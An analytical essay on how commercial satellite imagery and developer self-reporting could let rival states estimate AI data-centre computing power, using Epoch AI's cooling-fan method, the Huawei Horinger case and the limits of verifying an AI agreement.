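
The best example of third-party pictures helping two enemies involved government aircraft. Under an agreement of September 1975, Egypt and Israel pulled their forces apart in the Sinai desert. American planes photographed the area every week or so, and the United States gave the photographs to both sides and to the United Nations. Egypt and Israel had agreed to the flights, the pictures covered a limited area, and each side knew that the United States was supposed to report violations by the other. A company selling pictures of the same desert would not guarantee any of these conditions.

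### When silence reassures

A government that can't afford its own satellite images usually has to rely on what others publish. If nobody reports anything alarming, it has to decide how much that should reassure it.

Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour is preparing to attack. Satellite pictures would show signs of preparation in 90% of real cases, and would also show apparent signs in 5% of innocent ones, perhaps because of an exercise. If the government sees all the pictures and finds no signs, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

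(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%

A government can relax a great deal when satellite pictures are clean, meaning they show no sign that its neighbour is preparing an attack. To calculate the remaining risk, take the chance that the neighbour is preparing an attack and the pictures miss it, then divide it by the sum of that chance and the chance that the neighbour is innocent and the pictures are clean.

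Now suppose that it sees only what companies publish, and that they withhold half of all apparent signs. A real attack would then produce public silence 55% of the time, because the pictures miss it in 10% of cases and the companies hold back the signs in another 45%. An innocent neighbour would produce silence 97.5% of the time. The estimate after silence becomes:

(0.1 × 0.55) ÷ (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.975) ≈ 5.9%

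The risk is now about five times as high as it would be if the government had seen every picture, even though it has heard nothing in either case. The table shows other rates of withholding.

| Share of apparent signs withheld | Estimated chance of attack after public silence |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| A quarter | 3.6% |
| Half | 5.9% |
| Three quarters | 8.0% |
| All | 10% |

Withholding reduces the credibility of bad news much less than that of good news. If companies withhold real and false signs of preparation equally often, a published sign raises the estimate to about 67%, whether they withhold none of the signs or half of them. But if officials know which signs are real and suppress 90% of those while letting the false ones through, a published warning raises the estimate to only about 17%, and silence leaves it at 9.6%.

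If a government suspects a company of withholding findings, the effect is the same as if the company actually withheld them. Suppose a company publishes everything it finds, but the government thinks it equally likely that the company publishes everything or withholds half. Silence then lowers the government's estimate only to 3.6%, the same as if the company withheld a quarter. A company's silence can therefore reassure others only if the company is known to publish bad news.

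Whether a company's pictures reassure a rival state also depends on which country they expose. If an American company often publishes pictures of Russian tanks, Iran can see that it will expose Russia but cannot tell from them whether it would expose an American build-up. Iran would learn more from a picture that embarrassed the company's own government or its largest customer. Planet sold such pictures in the first week of the 2026 war, including those of the damaged American headquarters in Bahrain, and a few days later it began withholding pictures.

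A fixed delay does less damage to this kind of trust than selective withholding. If a company publishes every picture after 14 days, a government that sees no warning can lower its estimate to 1.2%, but only for the situation two weeks earlier. That is little help against an attack that takes three days to prepare, but quite useful for slower work such as building missile silos. Vantor's rule of never giving news organisations pictures of American or allied forces is just as predictable, but it means that Iran should not change its estimate at all when Vantor's free releases show no American build-up in the Gulf.

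## What the record implies for AI developers and AI data centres

Governments now want to know how much AI computing power their rivals have, as well as how many missiles. Companies train and run AI models in data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips, and a country with more of these chips can generally build and use more capable systems. Private satellites can photograph the data centres, so they might show one state how fast another is adding computing power. AI developers might also try to reassure foreign governments directly by reporting on their own work. The experience of the imagery firms gives more support to satellite monitoring than to self-reporting by developers.

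### Counting fans

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group compiles its public directory of large AI data centres. The group starts with news reports, company announcements and free satellite pictures. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They get sharper pictures from Vantor and Airbus, among others.

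The pictures can reveal a data centre's power because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. The equipment that gets rid of the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Analysts can count the units and, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, the fans on each one. Epoch AI used manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given the number and width of its fans and the floor space it takes up. The estimate is then:

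IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights. To get the power of the whole site, the analysts normally multiply IT power by 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon, whose buildings tend to be efficient, and by 1.4 for other companies.

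At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, every fan 5.5 metres wide. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit stated the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. Engineers allow 3 gallons a minute for each "ton" of cooling and 4,396 watts per ton, so the permit implies:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

Epoch AI estimates a data centre's IT power from the cooling equipment visible in imagery, and expects 80% of its figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. A site that it puts at 100 MW therefore probably has between about 70 and 140 MW. Epoch AI measured this error on the same cases it used to tune its model, so the model could do worse on unfamiliar designs. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1,500 MW, which is unrealistic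 for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious fans, though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Permits and company statements help to catch such mistakes. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, which list the number of generators and the power of each. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates based on different evidence ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

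Substations offer another way to check a data centre's power supply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes such a check at Colossus, a data centre that the developer xAI built in Memphis. The local utility had said that a planned substation there would supply 150 MW. A later substation looked about the same size, so it probably supplied about 150 MW too, which was consistent with the utility's announcement. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

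### A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia

Some countries publish few permits, so analysts studying them have to rely more on images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate the computing power of a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the buildings in the northern zone, which have few cooling towers and so probably don't hold powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment.

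To judge whether the buildings were running, they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured "ghosts" around the fans. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour. By 18 August 2026 three of the four buildings had shown signs of operation.

The table follows the estimate step by step, using their article and a dated record of the site, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

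| Step | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IT power of all four buildings | 286 MW | Cooling equipment in the images |
| After allowing for empty racks | About 217 MW | A reported occupancy of about 76% in the surrounding district |
| In the three running buildings | 170 MW | Moving fans, vapour and parked cars in the images |
| Chips in those three | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Estimates of what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened |
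| Computing power | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's statements about the newer chip's performance |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, an almost fourfold range. Much of that uncertainty probably comes from the later steps. An image can show how much heat a building can shed, but not whether its racks are full or which chips are in them.

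The estimate is still good enough for some purposes. For example, it could reasonably reassure an American official who feared that the Horinger campus had caught up. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated computing power, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of its estimated range.

### The rest of China

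That official would still have to wonder about other sites. By August, Horinger had used only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March, so most were elsewhere. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one run by the company VNET at Ulanqab and another Huawei campus at Wuhu. Their search could miss a site deliberately built outside those regions.

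Epoch AI estimates that its data centre directory covered 46% of the world's AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of the sites in the directory are in the United States.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted many more buildings in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the country's capacity at more than 24 GW across over 1,000 facilities, compared with 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026. These totals include ordinary data centres as well as AI ones. Published estimates of China's capacity had differed by a factor of 15, which suggests that outsiders knew little about it. Outsiders can check Epoch AI's figures more easily than SemiAnalysis's, because Epoch AI publishes its calculations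 while SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data.

Chip sales provide another way to check for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think a fuller search would leave about a million unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very high, at almost nine times the number of chips running at Horinger.

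### What satellites miss

Researchers studying how states could verify an AI agreement consider overhead images useful but limited. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think satellites could detect the construction of data centres, chip factories and power plants, and that this monitoring would take less than a year to set up. Infrared images might also show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature all day, as a data centre does when its chips run constantly.

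Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one. The contrast between the zones at Horinger suggests that analysts sometimes can, though Cottier and Bye also had Huawei documents that described the servers.

SatVu, a British company, sells thermal satellite images with 3.5-metre pixels. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says that these images can reveal when a data centre starts running, and whether only one building on a campus is drawing power. The document is an advertisement, but its claims are physically plausible.

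Small sites are much harder to find because their cooling equipment looks like that of other buildings. The table lists the sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten consider.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Can a satellite pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on a building this small | Usually, if nobody has hidden it |
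| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

The 10 MW threshold is based on one test of image-recognition software. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, but four is a small sample. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a country the size of China. The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious even about large sites, because their buildings may look too generic for an analyst to find without knowing roughly where they are.

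To hide a site, someone could also generate power off the grid or disguise the cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be hard to hide. A secret site as powerful as Horinger is therefore possible. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect images to help most when inspectors can visit the places that look suspicious.

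No satellite can show whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or working for an army. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a site that is too small to matter today may matter later. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that a model can gain abilities without new training if it gets more computing time for each answer.

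Governments make a political choice about how much of this uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the US government wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from an expert on detecting explosions. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have a similar argument about how large an undeclared site they could accept missing.

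*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that borrows the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's promise not to interfere with the other side's national technical means. That promise would protect China's own satellites passing over Tennessee. It would probably not stop the US government from asking Vantor to withhold images of the same place, and the 2026 restrictions did cover an air base in California. China could manage without Vantor, but a country with no satellites might have no alternative except Airbus or a Chinese supplier.

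### Do public maps help attackers?

The war with Iran has made the location of data centres a military matter. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Iran also claimed to have struck two Amazon sites in Bahrain. Free Sentinel-2 images supported the claim but did not show how bad the damage was, and Amazon declined to comment, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

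On 3 April an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. The Next Web (2026) reported that the video opened with a blurred satellite view, then cut to sharp night-vision footage and the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google". Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) treats the threat as serious because Iran had already attacked commercial data centres.

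Concern about attacks on data centres has spread beyond the Gulf. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that the largest AI campuses will become high-value targets. Experts told Axios, in *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), that sites in the United States could also be vulnerable. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that where to build AI data centres has become a strategic decision.

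How much attackers gain from public maps is less clear. The security company Resecurity claims in *GEOINT in the Iran War* that Iranian operatives used Google Maps and similar services to locate data centres. They could certainly have done so, but a vendor's claim is weak evidence that they needed to. An article in The Conversation suggests that Iran may have hit the Gulf sites simply because they were large, fragile and poorly defended.

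A data centre can't move, so delaying satellite images of it by two weeks would hardly protect it. Blurring one on Google's map didn't protect it from Iran either. A detailed directory might still save a weaker attacker some work, because it labels the substations and cooling equipment and shows which buildings are running. Removing those labels in wartime would be a modest precaution. But if the directory also removed the sharp images, outsiders could no longer check its count of cooling fans.

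### Could AI developers do what imagery firms did?

An AI developer that tells foreign governments it is being careful is giving evidence about itself, whereas Epoch AI's analysts can study Huawei without asking the company.

| | Imagery firm | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on | Other states and companies, without their consent | Its own models, chips and tests |
| Reason to shade the report | To please a customer or its government | The same, and to protect its own reputation, sales and secrets |
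| Outside check | Another company's picture of the same place | Often none, because the developer holds the evidence |
| Dependence on its home government | Licences and contracts | Contracts, permits for power, and permission to export chips |

The strongest argument for relying on developers is that they know things no satellite can see, such as which chips they have, what they are training and how their models behaved in safety tests. They may also be able to support their claims with evidence. Daley describes chips that could certify cryptographically how a company had used them without revealing the details of the training. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training run to see whether they got the same result. A developer that reports its own failures gives foreigners some reason to believe its favourable reports, much as Planet did when it sold pictures of damaged American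 bases.

The best argument against relying on AI developers for transparency between states is that a rival government mainly fears what the developer's own government will do. One data centre may serve ordinary customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, and the company may not be free to discuss its intelligence and military work. A Chinese official who read an American developer's honest safety report would still not know what the Pentagon was doing with the same model.

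Companies also present themselves favourably. In April 2025 Khazna, an Emirati firm, announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that a picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was nearing completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". In Memphis, aerial photographs from the same spring showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's site, though the company had permits for 15. It began removing the extra turbines after the public complained. Outsiders could check both sites because steel and turbines stand in the open, but they could not check a safety test from photographs because it runs inside a computer.

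Governments can put pressure on developers as well. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, an American developer, allow unrestricted use of its models for any lawful military purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", according to *The Cloud Is a Battlefield*, from the personal newsletter The Drey Dossier. A foreign government could find the refusal somewhat reassuring, but it could also conclude that the next company, having seen the penalty, would give in.

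Records that prove a developer kept to a limit may also show a rival how quickly that developer can bring chips into use and where its bottlenecks are. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to share less, and the other side becomes less certain and then demands more intrusive access. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work against a determined state.

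On balance, a developer is a poor substitute for an imagery firm. It is more like the operator of a nuclear plant, whose declarations are useful because inspectors can check them against images and site visits. If Huawei declared 20,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, outsiders would have good reason to doubt it, because the low end of the satellite estimate is 36,000. If it declared 50,000, satellite images could not disprove it, and someone would have to go inside to check.

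Cloud companies come closer to the role imagery firms played. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from companies like Oracle and Amazon. These companies could confirm how much computing a customer uses, but they have their own commercial secrets, and an American cloud company answers to the same government as its American customers.

### Conditions for believing a developer

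Some of the problems with satellite imagery in 2026 suggest that evidence from several jurisdictions would do the most to make a developer's reports believable. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and two South Korean firms and one American firm make the fast memory those chips need. Their sales records could test a developer's count of its own chips. China might fairly object that these companies are all in the United States or places friendly to it, so one American request could stop them all from sharing their records. The records would also reveal little about chips made in China.

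Planet depends on governments for most of its revenue, so it had much to lose by refusing an official request. A developer that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers would be harder to pressure because it could better afford to lose a government contract. The Anthropic dispute suggests that this protection is partial, because a "supply chain risk" label could also drive away private customers that work for the Pentagon.

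A developer could also fix its publication rules in advance, since foreign readers would learn little from a developer that changed its rules as quickly as Planet did. It could promise to publish the same facts on set dates, whatever they showed, including the total computing it used for training and every serious safety failure. A short delay in reporting would matter little for construction, since Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation. It would matter more for training because, as Daley notes, a report that arrives after a company has trained and copied a forbidden model comes too late to serve as a warning.

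Finally, a developer could keep a public record of each report it delayed or cut, in more detail than Planet's notices to its customers. The record could give the reason and name whoever requested the change, without revealing the report's contents. If the developer's government can forbid such a record, a year without bad news from the developer will do little to reassure foreign readers.
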